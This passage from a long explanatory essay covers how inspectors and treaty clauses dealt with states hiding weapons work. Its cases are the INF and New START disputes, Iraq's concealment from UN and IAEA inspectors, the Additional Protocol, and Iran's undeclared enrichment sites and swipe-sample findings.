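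The lack of detail also misled people who believed the accusation. Mark Schneider, an analyst at the National Institute for Public Policy, wrote in February 2014 that the missile was "almost certainly the R-500", judging from photographs and Russian press reports. His essay reappears in Schneider (2026), *The INF Treaty and New START*. The State Department later said that the 9M729 was a different missile from the R-500, so on Washington's evidence Schneider was right about the violation but wrong about the missile.

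Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, called the American claims fabrications. He described the 9M729 as an upgraded version of a missile from the permitted Iskander-M system and said that it had flown less than 480 kilometres in a maximum-range test in September 2017. Russia also accused the United States of breaking the treaty with its armed drones, the target missiles used in its missile defence tests and its land-based Mk 41 launchers, as The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) reports.

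The treaty's own forum, the Special Verification Commission (the INF counterpart of the SCC), met in November 2016 and December 2017 without settling anything. In January 2019 Russian diplomats reportedly offered to display the missile and demonstrate its range if the United States would show that its Mk 41 launchers in Romania could not fire banned missiles. Washington refused and insisted that Russia destroy the 9M729. A week later Russia showed foreign attachés and reporters the missile's canister and said the missile was longer than its permitted relative because it carried a larger warhead and guidance system. American officials stayed away, with some reason, since a missile's range cannot be determined from its canister. The flight demonstration that Russia had reportedly offered might have told them more, but only if Russia filled the tank and chose a flight path that showed the missile's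 full range.

The United States gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019, Russia suspended its own participation the same day, and the treaty ended on 2 August. The British House of Commons Defence Committee's *Missile Misdemeanours* (2019) held Russia solely responsible and rejected the theory that Washington left so that it could put missiles in Asia. The Diplomat suggested that the violation was not the whole reason for the withdrawal, and pointed to John Bolton, the national security adviser. Both could be partly right, since a real violation could also have given Washington a convenient reason to leave.

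The United States based its charge on the ban on possessing, producing and flight-testing such missiles, not on the concealment ban in Article XII. Article XII probably would not have covered the disguise, because it forbids measures that impede verification by satellites and other national means. Those means apparently recorded both sets of flights, which Russia had made to look innocent. The INF Treaty's inspections could not help either, because they had ended in 2001, thirteen years after the treaty came into force.

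### The end of New START

In New START's first eleven months, American inspectors made 16 visits to Russian sites and Russian inspectors made 17 to American ones. Both sides stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In August 2022 Russia told Washington that it was temporarily withdrawing its sites from inspection, arguing that sanctions and travel restrictions put its own inspectors at a disadvantage. In January 2023 the State Department declared that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing inspections.

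Vladimir Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending the New START treaty. He objected that the United States wanted access to Russian nuclear bases while it was helping Ukraine to attack them. Russia promised to stay within the treaty's numerical limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid because the treaty provided for withdrawal and did not mention suspension. It kept observing the limits but withheld its own data in response.

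This accusation also had little to do with the non-interference clause, because refusing to admit inspectors does not hide weapons from satellites. But the refusal still crippled verification, because New START limited deployed warheads and a satellite cannot see how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. Schneider reports that the State Department concluded in 2026 that Russia had probably exceeded the treaty's central limits more than once in recent years. He thinks Russia may also have used the years without inspections to load many more warheads. That is possible, and inspections were meant to check such claims.

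New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep its numerical limits for another year, but the United States, which wanted China included in any new agreement, did not take up the offer. Accounts of what replaced the treaty differ. Two days after it expired, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. *Садитесь, тройка!*, an article in the Russian business daily Kommersant, said the two countries no longer had even tacit understandings. By August there was no dialogue at all, according to a source cited in Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026).

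Each government blamed the other. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reports in *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026) that Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva blamed the failure on Washington's wish to keep its nuclear options open. According to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, on 20 October the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called for urgent talks and described the lack of any treaty framework as extremely dangerous. Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), also published by Sputnik, reports that Donald Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks. That agreement does not by itself restore inspections or protect satellites.

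When New START expired, the United States and Russia lost the last non-interference clause attached to a limit on their nuclear forces. A narrower clause probably survives in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which caps underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons and appears to forbid interference with the national technical means that verify the cap. The treaty renews automatically every five years unless one side gives notice, and neither seems to have done so. It does not appear to ban concealment. If it is still in force, Russia may not blind the American satellites that watch Russian test sites, but it may put roofs over its launchers.

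Other candidates are weaker. Russia left the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in 2023, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force. Kommersant notes that several Cold War agreements on reducing the risk of accidental war remain valid, including one from September 1971. That agreement requires each side to report signs of interference with its missile warning systems, but it does not ban interference.

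### Did a complaint about hiding ever end a treaty?

No treaty ended over concealment alone. The *Interim Agreement* and START I expired on schedule, in 1977 and 2009. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 because it wanted to build missile defences. The nearest case is SALT II, which never entered into force. In May 1986, after the treaty would have expired, Ronald Reagan announced that the United States would no longer observe its limits. His administration cited Soviet violations, including encryption and a new type of ICBM that it considered forbidden.

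This makes it harder to call the clauses foundational. The Congressional Research Service describes national technical means as the foundation of verification in both START treaties, which is a fair description of how the two sides monitored each other. But if the parties had also considered concealment a fundamental breach, it would probably have endangered a treaty at least once in 54 years. The complaint that did endanger the ABM Treaty was about a radar the Soviet Union was building in the open near Krasnoyarsk, more than 700 kilometres inside the border. The treaty allowed early-warning radars only at the edge of a country's territory. *National Security Decision Directive 313*, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, gave the American delegation its instructions for the treaty's 1988 review. It warned that Washington might have to declare the radar a material breach, which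 can entitle the other party to suspend or end a treaty.

No government left a treaty over shelters or encryption, perhaps because leaving would have released the other side from its promises not to hide things or interfere with satellites. The government that left would then have seen less than before. Leaving makes more sense when the other side has already gained a forbidden weapon, as Washington believed in 2019. The clause was therefore worth keeping even when the other side was bending it, which made it hard to enforce.

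Critics at Heritage wrote that the Soviet Union had made the verification provisions practically worthless without directly violating them. By the 1980s many analysts argued that the United States would do nothing even if it caught the Soviet Union cheating. Reagan officials rejected the older standard of "adequate" verification, which required that the United States be able to detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. They wanted "effective" verification, which would also catch small violations, because tolerating those was politically damaging. The Congressional Research Service found that officials who had to defend a treaty before the Senate used the two standards in much the same way.

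The defenders' case rests mainly on the 1970s, when the SCC received complaints about conduct that fell short of a violation. The United States objected to the shipyard covers while it could still count the submarines, without having to prove cheating. That would have been difficult if the treaty had left it only public accusation or silence. Critics are right that the results were modest and that the Soviet Union sometimes stopped only when it had what it wanted.

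Everard argues in *Arms Control Discourse* that the SCC was particularly active under Jimmy Carter, that the first Reagan administration heavily downplayed it, and that public charges of cheating made useful discussion harder. The 1988 instructions fit this account. They described a second SCC session that year as unnecessary and told the delegates to avoid technical discussions, but left open an autumn session if Moscow agreed to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar. Moscow agreed in 1989, six years after Washington first complained. This supports the critics, since private talks had not moved the Soviet Union and sustained public pressure may have. But the radar was visible from space throughout, so the Americans could safely wait.

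## What did Iraq hide from inspectors, and what did the hiding cost?

In the 1980s Iraq built plants to enrich uranium for a bomb. Inspectors regularly visited the country but did not find the plants until after the Gulf War of 1991. Over the next twelve years Iraq first hid weapons it had, and then could not convince other governments that they were gone.

### The programme that the accounts left out

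Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards. In practice, Iraq mostly reported what nuclear material it had and where, and inspectors checked the reports against what they found. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes a system that concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. To find a secret plant, the IAEA relied on its own limited information and on tips that national intelligence agencies chose to pass on.

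Iraq's accounts of its declared nuclear material could be correct without revealing the weapons programme. The declared material was mainly reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad. Inspectors visited about twice a year and found it in place. The enrichment programme used other uranium, in buildings that the inspectors had no routine right to enter, some of them at Tuwaitha itself.

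The IAEA also had the formal right to request a "special inspection" elsewhere in a country, but it needed a reason, and inspectors who saw only declared buildings were unlikely to find one. Before 1991 the agency had never used this right at an undeclared site.

Iraq's main enrichment method was electromagnetic isotope separation, which the United States had used during the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient. A separator sends charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs, slightly more tightly than the path of uranium-238. The radius of the path is proportional to the square root of the atom's mass, so the two radii differ by about 0.6 percent. After a half circle with a radius of 1.2 metres, the isotopes land about 15 millimetres apart, far enough for separate containers to collect them. Each machine produces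 very little, so a plant needs many machines with heavy magnets.

The Iraq Survey Group (2004), the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, lists two such plants, at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat. The group thought that by January 1991 Iraq had been within a few years of producing a nuclear weapon. The Gulf War, in which coalition aircraft badly damaged Iraq's nuclear facilities, and the sanctions and inspections that followed stopped the programme.

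### Trucks, helicopters and a car park

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* set the terms of the cease-fire in April 1991. Iraq had to declare and give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with ranges over 150 kilometres and its nuclear weapons programme, and it could not freely export oil until it had done so. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would carry out most of the inspections, and the IAEA would handle the nuclear ones with UNSCOM's help.

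Iraq's declarations of 18 and 28 April were both incomplete. In late June, IAEA inspectors went to two military sites near Baghdad to look for enrichment equipment. Iraqi guards kept them out of the first while the equipment was removed. At the second, near Fallujah, the inspectors photographed trucks carrying away parts of the magnetic separators, and Iraqi soldiers fired shots over their heads. Iraq's choice of enrichment method made the equipment harder to hide, because the magnets were too big to move discreetly.

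The Security Council sent the heads of UNSCOM and the IAEA to Baghdad with a senior UN official to demand the missing items. On 7 July Iraq admitted to much more than it had declared in April, and on 18 July the IAEA's Board of Governors found that Iraq had broken its safeguards agreement.

UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* records continued obstruction. On 6 September Iraq blocked the first team that meant to use helicopters. Later that month IAEA inspectors found a large quantity of documents about Iraq's efforts to acquire nuclear weapons. Iraqi officials took some of them back, and when the inspectors refused to surrender a second set, Iraq would not let them leave with it. The team spent four days in the car park. Iraq gave way after the President of the Security Council threatened enforcement action by member states.

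### A concealment ban for one country

On 15 August 1991, between the incidents with the trucks and the documents, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 707 (1991)*. It condemned Iraq for concealing activities and demanded "full, final and complete disclosure" of its weapons programmes. It also required Iraq to stop "any attempt to conceal, or any movement or destruction of" relevant material and equipment without first notifying UNSCOM and obtaining its consent.

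Besides this ban on concealment, Resolution 707 also banned interference. Inspectors could fly aircraft and helicopters anywhere in Iraq, for surveillance and other purposes, "without interference of any kind". The full text in *UN Demands Full Iraqi Disclosure of Weapons Programs* (1991) shows that the resolution was much stricter than the clauses Washington and Moscow had written for themselves.

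Washington and Moscow had exempted ordinary building practices and environmental shelters, but Iraq got no exemption for normal operations. It had to ask even to move a relevant machine from one factory to another for repairs. The ban on movement and destruction also applied regardless of motive, so moving such a machine unannounced was a breach even if Iraq was not trying to conceal it. The two superpowers had to argue in the Standing Consultative Commission about whether a cover counted as concealment. In Iraq's case, the President of the Council declared in September that UNSCOM was the sole judge of which documents, sites and materials were subject to inspection.

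Iraq also had different reasons to comply than the superpowers did. Each superpower stood to lose the protection of its own satellites if the arrangement collapsed, but nobody had promised Iraq anything comparable. It complied, when it did, because it wanted the sanctions lifted or feared an attack. These motives gave the Council plenty of leverage for a single demand, such as releasing the team in the car park, but much less for getting Iraq to disclose what inspectors did not know about.

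The resolution was meant to disarm Iraq, but it prohibited Iraq from destroying anything on its own. This is because inspectors who watch a missile being destroyed can cross it off the list, whereas if Iraq destroys it alone, they have only Iraq's word that it is gone.

### Weapons that nobody saw Iraq destroy

Iraq secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, according to the Iraq Survey Group. It also hid some missiles and components until late that year, then apparently destroyed them too. Iraq presumably chose secrecy because handing the weapons over would have meant admitting that its April declarations were false. Resolution 687 required destruction under international supervision, so the secret destruction violated it, and any destruction after 15 August also violated Resolution 707.

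Iraq no longer had the weapons, but most of the evidence of this was gone too. Suppose a country made 100 warheads, fired 30 in a war, and destroyed 50 while inspectors watched. The remaining 20 are "unaccounted for". They might be in a bunker or in pieces at the bottom of a pit, and without reliable records the number is 20 either way. It is the size of the gap in the records, although people tend to hear it as an estimate of a stockpile.

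In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan, where he told UN officials that he had ordered the weapons destroyed. Iraq then led inspectors to a large collection of weapons documents at a chicken farm that had belonged to Kamel, and blamed him for hiding them. It also admitted that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme, after using a cover story for years to protect the main production plant, Al Hakam. According to the Survey Group's *Regime Strategic Intent*, Iraq also admitted hiding Scud-type missiles so that it could rebuild its missile force later, but insisted that it had destroyed them all by the end of 1991.

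The inspectors could not verify this, and the admissions reasonably made them more suspicious, because each one proved that an earlier declaration had been a lie. UNSCOM's inspections became more intrusive. But Iraq's credibility was lowest at about the time it started to tell mostly the truth. A 2006 CIA review, in a passage quoted by PJ Media (2012), concluded that Iraq's statements had become largely accurate by the end of 1995.

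In testimony quoted by the Acronym Institute, Charles Duelfer, who led the Survey Group when it reported, told the US Senate that Saddam had also been deliberately ambiguous about his arsenal to deter Iran. Saddam feared that thorough inspections would reveal Iraq's weakness to Iran. He needed to convince the UN that he had disarmed while leaving Iran in doubt, and he never found a way to do both. Duelfer added that the regime, which had learned in the 1990s what inspectors looked for, "scrambled the types of signatures" they would search for. Iraq's own deception therefore made some of the evidence look suspicious even where nothing illegal remained.

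In 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating. The inspectors left at the end of the year and did not return until late 2002.

### The word "and" in Resolution 1441

The inspectors returned under Resolution 1441 of November 2002, in which the UN Security Council declared Iraq still in material breach and gave it a final opportunity to comply. Iraq had thirty days to submit a complete declaration of its programmes. Under paragraph 4, false statements or omissions in the declaration, together with failure to comply and cooperate fully, would be a further material breach.

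The "and" in the text could mean that Iraq was in further breach only if it both misstated something and failed to cooperate, or that either was enough. The United Nations press release announcing the resolution left out the second half of the sentence and called any false statement or omission a further breach. American government lawyers took the same position in *Whether False Statements or Omissions in Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Declaration* (2002), a memorandum for the Vice President's counsel, arguing that misstatements would be a breach "by themselves". They dated it 7 December, the day Iraq delivered its declaration.

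The longer reading is closer to the plain wording, and it makes more sense as a rule about concealment. A country that has lost its records will probably make mistakes in a declaration covering decades. Inspectors can correct those mistakes if the country gives them full access, but not if it shuts them out. Under the American lawyers' reading, an honest country with bad archives might be unable to avoid a breach.

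The United States and Britain alleged both false statements and a failure to cooperate in their follow-up draft resolution, which CBS News published, so they did not rely on the broader reading alone. They withdrew the draft in March 2003 without a vote and invaded Iraq. A legal commentary titled *Resolution 1441* still lists as a core issue whether that resolution provided a legal basis for the use of force.

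The American case also had a problem under any reading of "and". In its declaration, Iraq said it had no banned weapons. To call this false, a government had to know that the weapons existed, but much of the argument that they existed rested on Iraq's record of lying and on behavior that suggested it was hiding something.

### Reading obstruction as proof

In October 2004 Duelfer told the Senate that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles and ended its nuclear weapons programme after the 1991 war, according to Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*. The Survey Group found a few old, abandoned chemical munitions and no credible sign that Iraq had resumed production.

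The finding depends partly on interviews with prisoners who had good reason to play down what they knew because they feared prosecution. The Survey Group acknowledged this and checked their statements against captured documents. More importantly, investigators who controlled the whole country, and whose government badly wanted to find weapons, found no stockpiles. According to RFE/RL, Duelfer could not rule out that some stocks remained or had left the country, but he thought it unlikely.

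Western governments were broadly right about Saddam's intentions, though wrong about the weapons he had. The Survey Group concluded that he wanted to rebuild his arsenal once sanctions ended, though it found no written plan to do so. It also found designs for ballistic missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 kilometres, well over the 150-kilometre limit.

The CIA's 2006 review of its error about Iraq's weapons, obtained by the National Security Archive (2012), found that analysts had failed to look at Iraq's behaviour "through an Iraqi prism". Iraq behaved as they expected a country hiding weapons to behave, and they spent too little time asking how Saddam Hussein would behave if Iraq had already disarmed.

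Obstruction is weak evidence of weapons if a disarmed Iraq would obstruct inspectors almost as often as an armed one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst puts the chance that Iraq has weapons at 50 percent. If she expects a country with weapons to obstruct 90 percent of the time and a country without them 10 percent of the time, seeing obstruction should raise her estimate to 90 percent. But if she expects a disarmed Iraq to obstruct 80 percent of the time, because it wants to cover up old lies, keep Iran guessing and stop foreigners from learning about Saddam's security, the same obstruction should raise her estimate to only about 53 percent.

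Iraq's attempts to comply could also look like obstruction. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, told the United Nations about an intercepted conversation in which one Iraqi officer ordered another to "remove" mentions of nerve agents wherever they came up, and presented it as proof that Iraq was obstructing inspections. A later Pentagon study concluded that Powell and the intelligence agencies had misread the conversation, and that Iraqi cooperation had backfired because of Saddam's record, according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*. A country trying to remove the remnants of an abandoned programme may well send the same message as one trying to hide an active programme.

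The analysts did have good reason to distrust Iraq. It had hidden an entire enrichment programme from inspectors before 1991 and lied about biological weapons until 1995. Outsiders also had trouble learning the truth from Iraqis, because many senior Iraqi officers were themselves unsure until late 2002 whether the country had such weapons.

However, better evidence was available by early 2003. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that after months of renewed inspections his staff had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The inspectors reached this conclusion, which was correct, by visiting buildings, testing samples and interviewing people rather than by judging how cooperative Iraq seemed.

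Governments confused breaking the ban on concealment with breaking the weapons limit that the ban protects. Iraq had plainly broken the ban, repeatedly, and its secret destruction of weapons was itself a breach. But an accuser can prove concealment without knowing what was concealed, so a proven breach of the ban does not show whether the limit was also broken. Governments that assume it does lose the main advantage of having a separate rule.

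The hiding hurt both Iraq and the countries that invaded it. Sanctions devastated the Iraqi economy, which reached its lowest point in 1995, and they stayed in place partly because Iraq could not prove that it had disarmed. The regime thought ambiguity about its weapons would protect it, but it fell within weeks of the invasion. Time put the deaths in the war at 4,486 American troops, 318 from allied countries and untold thousands of Iraqis, and blamed largely false intelligence for the decision to fight. Fully documented disarmament would have removed the main public argument for the war, but Washington had other motives too, so it is hard to say whether it would have prevented the war.

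### What the Additional Protocol added

The discoveries of 1991 also changed safeguards for other countries. Baker credits the shock of Iraq's near success with driving policymakers to strengthen them. In 1992 the IAEA's board reaffirmed that the agency could demand special inspections at undeclared places. When it demanded one in North Korea in 1993, the government refused. Because a special inspection amounts to an accusation, the agency finds it hard to request one, and the country being inspected is likely to resent it.

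In May 1997 the board approved the model Additional Protocol, an agreement that a state can add to its existing safeguards agreement. Its provisions match the gaps that Iraq had used fairly closely:

| Where the older safeguards were weak | How Iraq used the gap | What the Additional Protocol added |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings on a nuclear site that held no declared material | Secret enrichment research at Tuwaitha | A description of every building on the site, and access to any of them |
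| Factories that made enrichment equipment | Production of separator parts in ordinary workshops | Declarations of who makes listed equipment, including electromagnetic separators, and where |
| Uranium mines and ore-processing plants | Uranium produced at home, outside the main accounts | Declarations of their locations and output, with access on request |
| Places the state had not declared at all | Plants at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat | Environmental samples, such as dust or soil, from locations the IAEA chooses |

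Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice of this "complementary access", or two hours if they are already at the site for another inspection. Enrichment leaves tiny particles that are hard to clean up, so a laboratory can tell from environmental samples whether somebody has enriched uranium there. The IAEA can ask for access without alleging a violation, which is why Baker describes the political bar as much lower than under the older agreements.

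The protocol is still far weaker than Resolution 707. A state can restrict what inspectors see to protect commercial secrets or sensitive technology, as long as they can do their job. If the state cannot let them take samples at an undeclared location, it has to make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the IAEA some other way. Each government also decides whether to accept the protocol. Iraq, defeated and under sanctions, had to accept inspections anywhere, at any time, but few governments would have volunteered for that.

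Baker reports that the combination of full safeguards and the Additional Protocol has had no known major failures. That is encouraging, but an undiscovered secret plant would not count as a known failure. The countries that accept and follow the protocol may also be the ones with the least to hide. A government that wants to hide something can refuse to sign the protocol or stop applying it, as Iran did in 2006.

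## What did Iran hide from inspectors, and how was it found?

Iran's safeguards agreement with the IAEA came into force in 1974, and inspectors have visited its declared nuclear sites since the mid-1970s. As in Iraq, most of the work Iran wanted to hide took place elsewhere. Inspectors got access to Iraq's files after its defeat in war, but Iran's hidden work came to light gradually over two decades, through exiles, foreign intelligence services, satellite images and specks of uranium dust.

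### Natanz and the Kalaye workshop

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, announced in Washington that Iran was secretly building nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. Some analysts suspect that a foreign intelligence service supplied the information. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, asked Iran about the claim the next month. His visit was planned for October but delayed until February 2003. Iran then showed him two enrichment plants under construction at Natanz, a pilot plant for about 1,000 centrifuges and a commercial one for more than 50,000. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, which moves the heavier uranium-238 towards the wall and leaves the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235.

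ElBaradei sent the agency's board three written reports on Iran that year. He wrote in the June report, *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), that Iran had imported about 1.8 tonnes of uranium compounds in 1991 without declaring them. The supplier had confirmed this only recently, after repeated questions from the IAEA. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Failed to Disclose Its Atomic Steps, Agency Says* suggests that the supplier was China.

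Iran also acknowledged that a workshop of the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran had made centrifuge parts, but said nobody had tested them with uranium, there or anywhere else. Inspectors asked to see the workshop and take samples. Iran answered that it had to allow such visits only under an Additional Protocol (the stronger agreement that the IAEA had designed after Iraq), which it had not yet signed. In March it let inspectors into part of the workshop but kept one building shut, saying it was a store and no keys were available. In May it opened the whole workshop but still refused to allow sampling. By the time inspectors took samples in August, Iran had refitted the rooms, saying it was turning a store into a laboratory.

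The samples were swipes, clean cotton cloths that an inspector wipes over a wall, bench or ventilation duct, seals in a bag and sends to a laboratory. Centrifuges run on uranium hexafluoride, a gas. When a little of it escapes, it reacts with moisture in the air and leaves solid particles. A particle a thousandth of a millimetre across contains roughly ten billion uranium atoms, enough for a laboratory to measure the share that is uranium-235. That share is about 0.7 percent in natural uranium almost everywhere on Earth, so a particle with a share of 3 or 30 percent came from an enrichment plant, though not necessarily one in the country where the inspector found it.

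Despite the refitting, the swipes from Kalaye contained particles of low-enriched uranium and highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235) that matched nothing Iran had declared. Inspectors had also found highly enriched particles at the Natanz pilot plant, in samples taken before Iran brought any nuclear material there. Iran said the particles had arrived on imported centrifuge parts, which meant giving up its February claim that the programme was home-grown and based on published information.

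Inspectors had other reasons to doubt Iran's story. Two small cylinders of the 1991 gas were 1.9 kilograms short, and Iran blamed leaking valves and the summer heat. In the August report, centrifuge experts judged that Iran could not have reached the level of development they saw at Natanz through simulation alone, without testing the process with gas. On 21 October Iran admitted that it had fed the missing gas into centrifuges at Kalaye between 1999 and 2002, reaching an enrichment of 1.2 percent. Earlier that month, officials had told inspectors that the Kalaye centrifuges had been scrapped, but at the end of October they brought the centrifuges out of storage.

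In his November 2003 report, ElBaradei concluded that Iran had worked on centrifuges for 18 years and had kept up a "policy of concealment" until the previous month. He also reported that Iran had separated plutonium, the other material that a bomb can use, in small experiments. But he had so far found no evidence that the hidden work was related to nuclear weapons. Iran said it had kept the work secret because disclosure might have brought more sanctions.

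The particles that caused the most alarm turned out to be among the least incriminating. A year later, in a 2004 report under the same title, the IAEA found that the evidence on balance supported Iran's claim that much of the contamination came from abroad. Diplomats quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Gaps Seen in Iran’s Nuclear Disclosure* said inspectors were confident that the parts came from Pakistan through the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. The swipes quickly proved that Iran's declarations were incomplete, but working out what had happened took much longer.

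The board took nearly two years to find that the breaches set out in the November 2003 report constituted non-compliance. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran over a suspension of enrichment and did not want to wreck the talks. The board made the finding on 24 September 2005, after Iran had restarted part of its programme. The resolution was one of ten on Iran that the board adopted between 2003 and 2009 (IAEA, 2011). In February 2006 the board reported Iran to the UN Security Council, and Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which it had followed voluntarily since late 2003.

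### When does a state have to declare a new plant?

Iran argues that it had no duty to declare Natanz in 2002, and it was probably right. Under the arrangements in force since 1976, Iran had to submit a new plant's design no later than 180 days before it brought in nuclear material, so it could lawfully leave an empty building of any size undeclared until then. In 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq, the IAEA's board asked states to report a plant as soon as they decided to build one. Iran accepted this stricter rule only on 26 February 2003, a few days after it had shown ElBaradei the plants. The IAEA did not list the construction at Natanz among Iran's failures.

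But Iran fed gas into the first centrifuge at the pilot plant on 25 June 2003. Under the old deadline, it would have had to submit the plant's design by 27 December 2002, about two months before it declared the plant. Iran might have started later if nobody had exposed the plant, so we can't infer its intentions from the dates. The argument also doesn't apply to Kalaye or the 1991 imports, because Iran had already received or used uranium in those cases.

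In March 2007, after the Security Council had imposed sanctions, Iran announced that it was going back to the 180-day rule. The IAEA replied that Iran could not change the arrangement alone. On 21 September 2009, Iran sent the agency a letter saying it was building another enrichment plant, presumably because it had learned that the plant had been discovered. Four days later, Barack Obama, Gordon Brown and Nicolas Sarkozy announced that the plant was inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom, and American officials said they had monitored it for years. Iran said it had decided in 2007 to build the plant, but satellite images suggested that work at the site began earlier. Fordow was to hold about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to fuel a power reactor but enough to make bomb material.

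Iran said that it wanted a protected reserve in case somebody attacked Natanz. Mohammad Eslami, the head of its atomic energy organisation, still makes this argument. According to JNS's *Iran: IAEA must condemn US, Israeli strikes before inspecting nuclear sites*, he said in November 2026 that Iran had built underground for protection and not to conceal its activities. American aircraft bombed Fordow in June 2025, which makes the motive easy to believe. Under the 1972 wording of the superpowers' clause, which banned only deliberate concealment, the motive might have been a good defence for the tunnel. But a mountain protects a declared plant as well as an undeclared one, so fear of an attack explains the choice of site better than it explains the delay in declaring it. (Iran could answer that an undeclared plant is also harder to target, which is true, and is an argument against declaring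 anything.)

### Sites that Iran cleared

In June 2004 the IAEA asked to visit Lavisan-Shian, a site in Tehran that had housed a Physics Research Centre with links to the Defence Ministry. Satellite images showed that Iran had removed all the buildings since the previous autumn. Iran said the ministry had to return the land after losing a dispute with the city, and supplied supporting documents. The IAEA found no evidence of nuclear material in soil and vegetation samples, but cautioned that such material would be very hard to detect after the demolition and that it could no longer verify what had gone on there. Iran listed eleven activities of the research centre but refused, for security reasons, to list its equipment.

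The IAEA had less right to demand access to Parchin, a large military complex, because its power to investigate possible weapons work is limited without a connection to nuclear material, as it acknowledged in 2004. Iran allowed a visit in January 2005. By September it had not answered a request for another, the Los Angeles Times (2005) reported, but it allowed a second visit in November. Inspectors found nothing unusual on either visit. From early 2012 they asked to see a building where they suspected Iran had tested explosives for a nuclear weapon. Satellite images then showed water running from the site, demolition, fresh earthworks and eventually pink sheeting over the building. When Iran opened it in 2015, Iranian staff took the swipe samples while inspectors watched remotely. The laboratory found two particles of processed uranium, too few to support a conclusion, and the IAEA complained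 that the clearing work had seriously undermined its ability to verify.

Resolution 707 forbade Iraq to move or destroy relevant material without consent. Under a similar rule, the earthworks at Parchin would have been a violation, but Iran was not bound by one. An ordinary safeguards agreement requires a state to account for its nuclear material, and a government that demolishes a building can say it never held any. The IAEA could call the work at Parchin suspicious, but it could hardly charge Iran with a violation on that basis alone.

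Clearing a site does not always remove the evidence. In January 2018 Israeli agents took an archive of nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran, and that September Benjamin Netanyahu told the UN General Assembly about another warehouse, at Turquzabad. Inspectors took samples there in 2019, and at Varamin and a site the IAEA calls Marivan in 2020. They found man-made uranium particles at all three (IAEA, 2025). The agency later accepted Iran's account of Marivan as a possible explanation. *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, May 2025) concluded that Iran had given no technically credible explanation for Turquzabad, Varamin and Lavisan-Shian, and that these sites had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s.

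| What Iran hid | What gave it away | How long it stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments in converting uranium, from 1981 | Analysis of laboratory waste | Up to 22 years |
| Uranium imported in 1991 | The supplier's confirmation | About 12 years |
| The centrifuge programme, from 1985 | Exiles, then swipes and missing gas | 18 years |
| The plants at Natanz, from 2001 | Exiles | A year or so |
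| Fordow | Western intelligence | Two years by Iran's dates, longer by the satellite images |
| Work at Lavisan-Shian, from 1989 | Satellite images of the cleared site | About 15 years; its full nature is still unknown |
| The Varamin site | Intelligence and documents, then swipes | More than 15 years |
| Equipment at Turquzabad | Israeli intelligence, then swipes | About 9 years, by the dates in The Truth International |

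The large construction sites in this list stayed secret for a few years at most, while small laboratories stayed secret for a decade or more. Inspectors usually learned where to look from outside tips, which they then checked with swipe samples. The conversion experiments are the clearest case of inspectors catching something through their own routine work. They found a uranium compound in waste that should not have contained it, and Iran then admitted to using uranium that it had written off in 1998 as lost in processing. The list includes only activities that were discovered, so it may make detection look more effective than it is.

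Iran objects to this reliance on outsiders. It denies ever having had a weapons programme. It called the May 2025 report politically motivated and accused Israel of feeding the agency false information, according to VOV's *Iran rejects IAEA report on nuclear activities*. The accusation has some force, since Israel wanted the agency to find Iran guilty and could choose which documents to share. But the inspectors collected the swipe samples themselves, so the results do not depend on Israel's honesty. Iranian officials have also suggested that saboteurs spread the uranium. Swipe samples alone cannot rule this out, but Iran has not accounted for the equipment it had kept at Turquzabad, and the IAEA does not know where it is.

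### A record that inspectors cannot rebuild

Continuity of knowledge is an unbroken record showing that material or equipment inspectors once checked has not moved or changed. After measuring a container's contents, inspectors put a numbered seal on it or point a camera at the storage area. If the seal is intact on the next visit, they do not have to measure the contents again.

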